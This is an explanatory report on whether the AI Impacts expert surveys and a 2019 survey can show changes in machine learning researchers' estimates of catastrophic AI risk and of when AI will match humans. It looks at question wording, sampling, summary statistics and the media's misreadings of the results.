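# Can surveys of machine learning researchers show whether beliefs about catastrophic AI risk have changed?

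## The surveys, their questions and the ways two results can differ

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys run by AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California. AI Impacts asks people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will match human abilities and what the consequences will be. It has run four waves of the survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the most contentious question, respondents state how likely it is that the long-run effect of very advanced AI on humanity will be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Writers in *The New York Times*, *The Economist* and *Politico* have cited the survey, and readers compare the waves to see whether experts are becoming more or less worried.

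In 2016 the median answer, the middle one when all the answers are put in order of size, was 5%. In 2019 a different team put a similar question to a similar group and got a median of 2%. The 2022 and 2023 waves of ESPAI both gave 5% again. Researchers may have become less worried for a few years and then more worried again, or their views may have held steady and something about the 2019 survey was different. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, although the median did not change, so it is unclear whether researchers became less worried in the year after ChatGPT came out.

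These numbers alone cannot settle it. A change of opinion is one reason why two surveys might disagree, and there are several others.

### Who asks, and whom

Katja Grace has led every wave, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. In 2016 she worked with John Salvatier, Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016). Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) wrote in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that they wanted forecasts to help policy-makers prepare for effects such as job losses. The question about catastrophe was also meant to find out how common worry is among researchers, because a collection of worried quotations from famous researchers shows only that some of them worry (Grace, *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, 2017). Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, helped to pay for the 2016, 2022 and 2023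 waves.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran the 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Two members of the team, Zhang and Dafoe, had also worked on the 2016 wave. But AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that the 2019 team reworded many of the questions and that much of the data is not directly comparable.

Both teams collected authors' names and emailed those whose addresses they could find. Until 2023 they took the names from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal. The response rate is the share of successfully contacted people who answered.

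| Survey | Dates | Authors invited | Respondents | Response rate | Answers on catastrophe | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | May–June 2016 | NIPS and ICML 2015 | 352 of 1,634 | 21% | 355 | 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019, part in March 2020 | NeurIPS and ICML 2018 | 524 of 2,652 | 20% | 373 | 2% |
| ESPAI 2022 | June–August 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML 2021, a random half | 738 of about 4,271 | 17% | 559 | 5% |
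| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR 2022 | 2,778 of 18,459 | 15% | 2,704 | 5% |

Grace's chart shows 355 answers on catastrophe in 2016, but the published paper lists only 352 respondents, probably because it left out some people who started the survey but didn't finish it. The 373 answers from 2019 include some from people who had taken part in 2016, whom Zhang and colleagues contacted separately.

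### The value question

The question about catastrophe depends on the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about what is feasible rather than what people will adopt. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used a less demanding definition, a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

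Respondents to what this report calls the value question assume that HLMI will exist at some point and assign probabilities totalling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad and extremely bad. The 5% figure is the median for "extremely bad".

So the 5% is conditional on HLMI arriving. A researcher who sees only a 50% chance that HLMI will ever arrive, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does, would answer 5% while believing that the overall probability of a catastrophe from HLMI is 2.5%. The question also has no deadline. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the date by which respondents collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. Someone who came to expect HLMI much sooner could also expect a catastrophe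 much sooner and still give the same answer to the value question.

The question behind the 5% gives extinction only as an example, so the figure is also not strictly a probability of extinction. AI Impacts concedes that it is unclear how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, and some respondents wrote in other disasters. Since 2022 it has also asked random groups of respondents separate questions about extinction and permanent disempowerment.

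### Median, mean and 10% share

Suppose that ten researchers put these percentages on an extremely bad outcome:

0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50

The median is 5, halfway between the fifth answer and the sixth. The mean, the sum divided by ten, is 10. The 10% share, the proportion of respondents who answer 10 or more, is 30%.

If the most worried person's answer drops from 50 to 10, the mean falls from 10 to 6, while the median and the 10% share stay the same. If that person stays at 50 and the two who said 10 and 20 drop to 5, the 10% share falls from 30% to 10% and the median is still 5. If, starting again from the original ten answers, three of the people who said 5 drop to 1, the median falls from 5 to 1 and the 10% share stays the same. Someone could therefore report that worry fell, or that it did not, by choosing which of the three numbers to publish.

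The median can stay at 5% while many answers change, because people answer in round numbers. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least 10%. That leaves about 20% who answered at least 5% but less than 10%, and presumably most of them answered exactly 5%. When respondents are ranked from least to most worried, this group runs from about the 42nd percentile to the 62nd, a range that includes the median. Nearly 8% of all respondents could have changed their answer from 5% to 0%, or almost 12% from 5% to 10%, without moving the median.

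In 2022 the median was much closer to the upper edge of the block. Of the 559 respondents, 48% answered 10% or more. If about a dozen others had done the same, the median would have doubled from 5% to 10%.

The mean has moved much more than the median, from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022 and back to 9% in 2023. Part of the rise came from the most pessimistic respondents. Grace's *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (AI Impacts, 2023) reports that the share who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 50% rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. The medians don't show this increase. The same post also warns against reading "median 5%" as "5% of researchers expect disaster".

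Each respondent's five answers had to add up to 100%, but the five medians in 2022 add up to 60%, so the medians taken together can't represent the views of any one respondent.

Round numbers also affect the 10% share, but in the opposite way. A researcher whose estimate rises from 4% to 6% will probably write 5 both times, and then no summary will show the change. But a small influence can move a researcher who hesitates between writing 5 and writing 10 into or out of the 10% share. If many researchers hesitate there, a minor event or a minor change to the questionnaire can move the share by several points.

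### What can make two waves differ

A difference between two published figures is a sum of up to six parts.

1. The same people may have changed their minds. Most readers assume that this is what they are looking at, but only a panel, in which the same people answer the same question twice, measures it directly. Zhang and colleagues tried one. They wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016 and could match the forecasts of 49. Those 49 pushed their date for a 50% chance of HLMI back from 2062 to 2076, while the full samples of 2016 and 2019 hardly differed (2058 and 2060). With so few people, the fourteen years could be luck.

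2. The field may contain different people. AI Impacts wrote to 1,634 authors for the 2016 wave and to about 4,271 for the 2022 wave, and the 4,271 were a random half of the addresses it had. The list had grown about fivefold, though better searching for addresses may explain some of that. Even if every author from 2015 was still publishing, they made up only about a fifth of the later list. If the newcomers worried more than the old hands, the field became more worried without anybody in it changing their mind.

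3. The surveyors may have drawn their names from a different list, which survey researchers call the sampling frame. The move from two publication venues to six in 2023 was a change of this kind.

4. Different people may have replied. In each of the four surveys about four fifths of the people contacted, or more, did not answer. Grace was frank about the 2016 wave: nearly four times as many researchers stayed silent as answered, and nobody knows what they thought. People also give up partway. Of those who agreed to take the 2016 survey, about three quarters got as far as the value question.

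5. The measurement may have changed. This covers the wording, the order of the questions and the form of the answer, as well as what the analysts do afterwards. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists changes to the order and flow of the questions among the differences from 2022. Analysis can matter even when the answers are identical. Averaging the probability curves of the 2016 respondents puts a 50% chance of HLMI at 2061. Zhang and colleagues took the median of the numbers that describe each curve instead, and the same answers gave 2058.

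6. The rest is chance. A different handful of people opens the email on a quiet afternoon, and the percentages shift a little.

Beliefs among researchers change only if individual researchers change their minds or the makeup of the field changes. The other four parts could change the published figures even if every researcher's views stayed the same.

Chance is the easiest of the six to size. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of respondents who gave some answer in two waves, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people who answered the question. The standard error of the difference between the shares, meaning the typical size of its random error, is

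SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

If nothing has really changed, two results will still differ by more than two standard errors about one time in twenty. In 2016, 3% of 355 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 50%, and in 2022, 9% of 559 did. The formula gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points for the difference. The observed rise of 6 points is four times as large, so chance is a poor explanation for it. The other five parts all remain possible explanations.

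The formula treats those who answered as a random draw from the researchers of interest, and it contains no term for the people who ignored the invitation. For the 38% in 2023 the random error is under one percentage point, even though 85% of those contacted never replied. A small standard error shows that the sample was large, which is a different thing from showing that it was representative. (For the median of answers that pile up on round numbers there is no comparably simple formula, which is a good reason to compare shares.)

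### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Every survey has faults, but many of them matter less for measuring a change in beliefs than for measuring beliefs at one time. Each published figure is the true figure plus an error, so the difference between two waves is the true change plus the change in the error. If the error is the same in both waves, it cancels out.

Suppose that in both survey years, 30% of all researchers would put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, but the survey shows 40% each time because worried researchers are more likely to reply. Both figures are ten points too high, but comparing them correctly shows no change. If the organisers offer more money in the second year, more of the busy and unconcerned researchers might reply, bringing that year's figure down to 33%. This is much more accurate, but the comparison now shows a seven-point fall even though nobody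 has changed their mind.

The bias does not always cancel exactly. Suppose that in every wave, worried researchers are twice as likely to reply as the rest. If their true share rises from 10% to 20%, the survey will show a rise from about 18% to 33%, which is in the right direction but about 15 points instead of 10. Still, a steady bias like this cannot produce a trend where there is none.

Each improvement to a repeated survey makes its results harder to compare with those of the previous wave. AI Impacts has sometimes chosen consistency over improvement. It asks some respondents for the probability of HLMI within certain numbers of years, and the longest period is 40 years, while the matching questions about other milestones use 50. The discrepancy began as a mistake, but Grace and colleagues kept it in 2022 and 2023 so that the answers would stay comparable. AI Impacts did improve other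 parts of the survey. In 2023 it invited authors from more venues, and 95% of respondents finished the survey, up from 73% in 2022.

AI Impacts argues that it can report changes over time accurately because its questions have stayed almost identical. Keeping the questions identical does remove most of the fifth part in the list above, but it doesn't remove differences in who was invited or who replied. AI Impacts can measure how much the remaining differences in wording matter without waiting for another wave, because on several topics it gives different versions of a question to random groups of respondents. Random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from luck, in what they believe and in how willing they were to take part, so a gap between their answers that is too large for chance must come from the question.

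## Different wordings of the extinction question put to the same researchers

AI Impacts has run an experiment of this kind on extinction itself. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, explained that the "extremely bad" outcome in the value question had come to seem ambiguous to her, so she added two questions that name extinction outright. AI Impacts added a third in 2023. Each of these extinction questions asks for a single probability:

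1. that "future AI advances" will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"
2. that human inability to control future advanced AI systems will cause it
3. that future AI advances will cause it within the next 100 years

Question 2 specifies a narrower cause than question 1, and question 3 has a deadline. Unlike the value question, none of the three is conditional on HLMI existing, so respondents who doubt that HLMI will ever arrive can give a lower probability of extinction. A disaster caused by AI less capable than HLMI also counts in the extinction questions, but not in the value question.

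In 2023 nearly all respondents answered the value question and then, at the end of the survey, one extinction question chosen at random. About half got question 1 and about a quarter got each of the others. In 2022 only some respondents got an extinction question, and they split almost evenly between questions 1 and 2. Nobody got more than one extinction question, so a gap between the answers to two of them in the same wave reflects either the wording or chance differences between the groups.

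| Question | Answers 2022 | Median 2022 | Mean 2022 | Answers 2023 | Median 2023 | Mean 2023 | 10% share 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI advances | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| 2: inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 3: AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | – | – | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Value question, "extremely bad" | 559 | 5% | 14% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

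### A special case that people rated as more likely

Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so nobody can consistently give the event in question 2 a higher probability than the event in question 1. The same is true of question 3, because it covers only extinction within 100 years and question 1 sets no time limit. Apart from chance variation, question 1 should therefore have the highest median, mean and 10% share.

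Question 2 produced higher answers on all three measures in 2023, and it had the higher median and mean in 2022.

Grace noticed this in 2022 and called it weird. She suggested it might be chance, since different people got the two questions and the median lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%. AI Impacts offered another possible explanation, the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. A story in which humans lose control of their machines may be easier to believe than the general claim that AI advances cause extinction, even though the general claim includes that story.

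Grace was right to be suspicious of the medians, because a few people's answers can double or halve them. About 340 of the 661 people who were asked question 2 in 2023 answered 10% or more. If ten of them had answered 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%.

The 10% shares are a better test. For questions 1 and 2 in 2023, the formula for the standard error of a difference gives

√(0.47 × 0.53/1,321 + 0.51 × 0.49/661) ≈ 0.024

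or 2.4 percentage points. The observed gap of 4 points is about 1.7 standard errors. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eleven, so the shares don't settle whether the wording had an effect.

The means point more firmly to an effect. Grace and colleagues published the standard deviation of the answers to each question, a measure of how widely they spread, and that is enough for a similar test. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of answers, the standard error of the difference between two means is

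SE = √( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ )

In 2023 the standard deviations were 23 points for question 1 and 26 for question 2, which gives a standard error of about 1.2 points for the gap between the means. That gap is 3.2 points, or 2.7 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. In 2022 the gap was in the same direction and larger, at 4.8 points, but this was only about 1.8 standard errors. Combining the two waves, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a gap of about 3.5 points, or 3.2 standard errors. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, and people do seem to give higher numbers when the question is about losing control.

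The means show this more clearly than the 10% shares because the gap is widest among people who gave high answers. In both waves, a quarter of those who got question 2 answered 29% or more. For question 1, the highest quarter of answers started at 24% or lower.

The representativeness heuristic or a misreading could explain the pattern. Question 2 refers to "human inability to control" advanced AI as though it were already a fact, so some respondents may have estimated how likely extinction is *if* humans cannot control AI. That is a different quantity and probably a larger one. The survey data can't distinguish between these explanations.

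Other gaps between the questions make sense. The 10% share is 6 points lower with the 100-year limit than without it, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors, but the limit changes what respondents have to estimate. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in the year 2300, if at all, could give a high answer to question 1 and a low one to question 3 without being confused.

The widest gap is the 10 points between questions 2 and 3. That is about 3.7 times its standard error of 2.7 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The gap is not a contradiction, since neither event is a special case of the other, but it combines two effects. Adding a deadline to question 1 lowers the share by 6 points, which is reasonable. Changing the cause in question 1 to loss of control raises the share by 4 points, which no consistent set of beliefs could produce.

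Where AI Impacts repeated its 2022 wording in 2023, the mean rose by half a point on question 1 and fell by about one point on question 2. Both changes are well within the random error, although with only about 150 answers to each question in 2022, a real shift of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed. But if one team had asked only question 2 in 2022 and another only question 3 in 2023, the median would have halved, from 10% to 5%, and the 10% share would have dropped from about 50% to 41%. Many readers would have concluded that researchers had become less worried.

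### Extinction or disempowerment

In 2023, the mean probability was higher for extinction or comparable disempowerment (16.2%, on extinction question 1) than for all extremely bad outcomes (9%, on the value question). The share of respondents who answered at least 10% was also higher, at 47% compared with 38%. The extinction questions were supposed to clarify what people mean by "extremely bad". If extinction and comparable disempowerment are only some of the extremely bad outcomes, they should get less probability than the whole category, and the difference would show how much of the worry is about other outcomes. Because they got more, the answers can't be used to measure this.

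Respondents may have had good reasons to answer the two questions differently. A person might regard a comfortable life under permanent machine rule as severe disempowerment but rate it only "on balance bad" in the value question. The format also differs, because the value question requires people to divide 100% among five outcomes, and anyone who wants to put something on each has less left for the worst. But the format was the same in 2022, when the two means were only about two points apart (14% and 15.7%), so it can't be the whole explanation.

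Because the answers to all these questions were fairly close, Grace and colleagues suggested that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes respondents had in mind might be extinction or something equally final. That is possible, but close answers are weak evidence for it. Someone who writes 5% for any remote but serious danger would give the same answer to each question even if they pictured a different disaster each time.

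Grace has since been more cautious. In the *FAQ* of October 2025, AI Impacts explains that the questions include disempowerment because Grace and her colleagues care about any outcome that is effectively the end of humanity, even if some people survive. This wording leaves the probability of literal extinction uncertain. Grace thinks extinction may account for only a small part of the combined probability, since in her experience AI researchers tend to worry more about other things. She also warns that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind, in which case calling the result "risk of extinction" would mislead people. Asking about the two separately would be the obvious way to find out, but fewer researchers would answer each question.

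Other researchers object to the questions more broadly. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey. He complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that some of its questions make people assume HLMI will be built, so that almost any result could support an alarming conclusion. This fairly describes the value question, but the extinction questions don't assume HLMI will be built, and people gave higher answers to them. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and regretted it, objects in the same article that the survey never specifies how AI would cause extinction. Question 2 comes closest to doing so. If the answers to it are any guide, a survey with more detail about the mechanism would produce higher numbers, though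 not necessarily better ones.

### "Greater than 10%" and "at least 10%"

Grace and colleagues describe the 10% threshold in two ways. In the text on the extinction questions, they write that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability "greater than 10%", but they label their chart of the same figures "10% or higher". The published version of the paper still uses "greater than" in one passage and "at least" in another.

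The figures must include people who answered exactly 10%, because the median answer to question 2 was exactly 10%. If 51.4% of the people who got that question had answered more than 10%, the median would have been higher.

The difference between "at least 10%" and "greater than 10%" matters because 10% is a popular round number. Suppose that 15% of those who got question 2 answered exactly 10%. Then 51% of them gave at least 10%, but only 36% gave more than 10%. A reader who compared the first figure from one survey with the second from another would find a drop of 15 points even if the answers were identical. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes the incorrect "greater than" sentence and also calls the 5% medians means.

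### The claim about half of AI researchers

In the spring of 2023, many people repeated the claim that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. The claim comes from 162 people's answers to question 2 in the 2022 wave.

The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit founded by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, did much to make the result famous. The first takeaway listed for its talk *The AI Dilemma*, released as a podcast on 24 March 2023, is that half of AI researchers see a 10% or greater chance that humans will go extinct "from their inability to control ...". This wording keeps the cause from question 2 but leaves out disempowerment, and it describes half of the respondents to one question as half of all AI researchers.

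On the same day, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, asked readers of *The New York Times* to imagine boarding a plane when half of its engineers saw a 10% chance of a crash. They wrote that over 700 top academics and researchers had taken the survey and that half of those had given at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment "from future A.I. systems". More than 700 people did take the survey, but fewer than a quarter of them were asked question 2. The essay also reports the result of question 2 in wording close to that of question 1, on which the median was 5% and fewer than half of respondents gave 10% or more. A month later the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) said twice in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an essay in *TIME*, that half of all AI researchers put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10% or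 more, leaving out both loss of control and disempowerment.

Some people were more careful. Ezra Klein, whose *New York Times* column appears in *Ezra Klein on AI*, quoted question 2 in full and gave its median. Lester Holt of NBC, in an interview with Harris and Raskin transcribed in *Video Link*, used "nearly half" with an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, which fits the 48% on the value question. Lovely, in *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, mistakenly attached "nearly half" to the wording about extinction and disempowerment. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* matches the 48% to the right question but gives it as a share of all 738 respondents, when only 559 answered that question.

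The critics soon made mistakes too. In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt called the claim false. She cited a count by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who found that only 81 people had put the probability at 10% or higher, and objected that so few people cannot represent a field of hundreds of thousands. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Mathias Sundin divided the 162 answers by the 4,271 people AI Impacts had contacted and reported a response rate of 4%.

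That 4% is misleading. Most people who took the survey were never shown question 2, and leaving people out at random doesn't make the rest less representative. The response rate that matters is the 17% for the whole survey, which is low enough to worry about. The size of the field matters little, because random error depends almost entirely on how many people answer. With 162 answers, the standard error of a 50% share is about 4 points, so the result is compatible with anything from about 42% to 58%. In 2023 four times as many people got question 2 and 51% of them gave at least 10%, so "half of respondents" has held up for that wording.

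Sundin's better objection is that Harris, Tegmark and Harari picked the question that produced the highest estimates. If they had chosen question 1, they would have had to write that the typical respondent saw a 5% chance. The plane analogy would also have included fewer worried engineers, though still a great many.

Weiss-Blatt called on *The New York Times* and *TIME* to issue corrections. The *Times* essay had no correction at the end of that April, and in 2026 the claim was still uncorrected on the websites of *TIME* and the Center for Humane Technology. Semafor did correct a different misreading. Its article *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* had stated that 5% of AI researchers believe AI will lead to extinction, and in September 2025 the editors changed this to a median probability of 5%.

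Grace responds to doubts about the wording by saying that no version of the question has ever had a median below 5%. In the *FAQ*, AI Impacts also combines the versions to argue that respondents' answers imply a median of at least 5% for the general risk, whichever question they got. Each respondent's probability that AI will cause extinction at any time and in any way must be at least as high as their probability that it will do so within 100 years or through loss of control.

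The similar medians across wordings are good evidence that no single loaded phrase produced the whole result. They are less useful for detecting a change in belief, because the median can stay the same when the distribution of answers differs. In 2023 the median was exactly 5% on the value question and on extinction questions 1 and 3, even though the share of respondents who answered at least 10% ranged from 38% to 47%.

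## How wording moves forecasts of when AI will match humans

Wording changes AI Impacts' forecasts of when machines will match humans by decades, while it changes answers to the extinction question by a few percentage points. The timing questions also provide the series' best measurements of framing effects, meaning differences in answers caused by how a question is put. AI Impacts ran the same two experiments on these questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, each time with random groups of respondents, so readers can compare the effect of the wording with the change from one wave to the next.

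### Naming a year or naming a probability

One experiment varies the form of the answer. Half of the respondents get what AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities format, in which they estimate how many years it will take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half get the fixed-years format, in which they estimate how likely HLMI is to exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. Respondents keep the same format throughout the survey.

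The two random halves gave different forecasts, even though someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of existing in 20 years can say so in either format. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw answers from 2023. The median respondent put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away with fixed probabilities but 40 years away with fixed years, where the median chance within 20 years was only 30%. Grace and colleagues, who turn each person's answers into a curve and average the curves, also found a factor of two, with a 50% chance in 17 years for fixed probabilities and 34 years for fixed years.

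The fixed-years format also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022, and it does so for single jobs and tasks as well as for HLMI. AI Impacts had already seen the effect in trial runs on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The gap is sometimes very wide. In 2023, the median respondent given fixed years put a 50% chance on machines being able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, but only about 15% of respondents given fixed probabilities put the 50% point later than that.

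It isn't clear which format better reflects what people think. After the 2016 wave, Grace and colleagues wrote that research on forecasting gives no clear guidance on which is more accurate, so they average the two. There are two possible explanations for why the answers differ, though both are guesses. Asking when HLMI will be 90% likely may suggest that it is bound to come, which would pull people's dates forward. Asking how likely it is within each of several fixed periods may lead people who have never thought about the matter to give a low probability for each one.

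The 2023 survey's published date of 2047 therefore combines answers from two halves of the sample, one at about 2040 and the other at about 2057. If AI Impacts gave three quarters of respondents the same question format in a future survey, the date would move even if nobody's expectations had changed.

Between 2016 and 2023, forecasts of HLMI moved earlier in both question formats. With fixed probabilities, the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 40 years to 20. With fixed years, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years rose from 30% to 50%. Mixing the formats can make this trend appear to reverse. The 2016 answer with fixed probabilities and the 2023 answer with fixed years both put a 50% chance 40 years away, so comparing them would suggest that researchers had pushed HLMI back seven years, from 2056 to 2063.

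### Every task or every job

In the other experiment, AI Impacts asks some respondents about jobs instead of tasks. Rather than HLMI, they forecast full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In every wave, respondents put FAOL much later than HLMI. It should come no later, because jobs are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

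| Averaged forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap between the 50% dates | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The raw answers differ just as much. In 2016, respondents given the fixed-years format put the median chance within 20 years at 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL.

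Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what explains the gap. The two questions differ in more than their wording, so the gap can't be treated as a pure framing effect.

Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", an instruction the 2022 questionnaire puts directly before the question (AI Impacts, 2022). People answering the FAOL question can allow for wars and other disasters that might stop research, which would make their dates later. A rough calculation shows that this can't explain much of the gap. When Adamczewski reran the 2023 analysis, the averaged forecast gave FAOL a 20% chance by 2051. HLMI has a 50% chance by 2047. If the two were the same event and the assumption were the only difference, respondents would have to think science has at most a 40% chance of escaping major disruption until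 about 2050, because 40% of 50% is 20%, and few AI researchers can be that pessimistic.

The questions that lead up to FAOL are a more likely cause. Respondents first forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to be automated and forecast when that will happen, so they have a hard case in mind when they reach FAOL. In 2016 the median times until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of automation were 50, 100 and 200 years for this last occupation, and 50, 90 and 200 years for FAOL. People seem to have more or less repeated the date they had just given. Respondents asked about HLMI see no such list and may think of tasks that machines already do fairly well.

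Some respondents may also see a real difference between the two events. If they take a "task" to be something short and self-contained, like translating a page or reading a scan, a job could include a good deal that isn't a task, such as noticing what needs doing, and FAOL would be harder to achieve. A preference for keeping human workers shouldn't affect the forecasts, because both definitions concern feasibility rather than adoption, though some respondents may ignore that.

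AI Impacts could separate these explanations by asking one random group the occupation questions before the HLMI question and asking another the FAOL question without them. Until it does, the gap reflects the combined effect of the definition, the assumption and the lead-in.

### The change from 2022 to 2023

Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL. Both shifts are smaller than the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL in 2023, and the HLMI shift is also smaller than that year's 17-year gap between question formats. The shifts could still be real, because a framing effect that is the same in both years cancels out when the years are compared.

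There are good reasons to think that the shift is real. AI Impacts kept the definitions of HLMI and FAOL and split respondents evenly between the two formats in both waves. Moreover, Grace and colleagues point out that even the later of the two 2023 formats, at 34 years, gives a shorter wait than the 37 years from both formats together in 2022. So even someone who had thrown away the half of the 2023 sample with the earlier dates would have seen a small move towards the present. (About one of those three years is simply the time that passed between the surveys.)

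The best evidence comes from comparing answers within a single question format. Grace and colleagues compared the fixed-probabilities answers from both waves using Yuen's test, which compares averages after dropping the highest and lowest answers. Without this trimming, one person who writes "a million years" would dominate the average. The trimmed average wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years. For FAOL it was 37.5 years shorter, with an interval from 13 to 62 years. Chance is a poor explanation for either shift, though the size of the FAOL shift is very uncertain.

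The test can't rule out a change in who replied. AI Impacts also invited researchers from more publication venues in 2023, but researchers from the added venues differed from the others by only about three months on when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing.

Forecasts for narrower abilities moved much less. Of the 32 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both years, 21 got an earlier date in 2023 and 11 a later one, and the average shift was one year. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Still, the decade-long shift in the HLMI forecast does not apply to all of the researchers' forecasts.

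### Why comparisons with 2016 are less clear

From 2016 to 2022, the 50% date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for FAOL moved 26 years later. The wording explains neither change. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, for example, defines FAOL the same way as the 2023 survey. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, and their answers ranged from a few years to never, so the 26-year shift could easily be due to chance.

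The one-year change in the HLMI forecast since 2016 is too small to mean anything, because published versions of the 2022 result differ by just as much. AI Impacts first reported it as 36.6 years, or 2059, and the later paper gives 2060. The size of the change also depends on whether one counts in dates or waiting times. The date barely changed in six years, but the wait fell from 45 years to 37, as it must when the forecast date stays about the same while time passes.

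Since 2016, forecasts have moved later for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that Grace and colleagues compare, and earlier for the other three. For some tasks a later date was unavoidable, so the shift doesn't necessarily show growing pessimism about AI progress. In 2016 respondents expected machines to beat the best human players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds by 2019. AI Impacts kept the question in 2023 whether or not machines could already do this. Respondents had to answer in years from the time of the survey, so even someone who thought machines had mastered the game by 2019 could not give a date before 2023, four years later than the original forecast.

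Over the longer period, the firmest result comes from comparing answers to the same question format. When researchers were given fixed probabilities and asked how many years until each was reached, their median wait for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 40 years in 2016 to 20 in 2023. The passage of time explains only seven years of that drop.

### From three numbers to a single date

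Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues calculated the 2047 date from these pairs in two steps.

First they fit a curve to each person's three points, to show how the probability rises year by year. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, and choose the curve that makes

(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²

as small as possible, where the p's are the respondent's probabilities and the q's are the curve's probabilities for the same years. With two adjustable numbers a gamma curve can pass through two points but will usually miss the third, sometimes badly. Adamczewski gives the example of a respondent who thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years. The fitted curve makes it 99.98% likely. In the formula this is a small error, but it turns odds of 9 to 1 into odds of several thousand to 1. He judges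 that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

The combined forecast changed little when Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three points, or when he used a formula that penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily.

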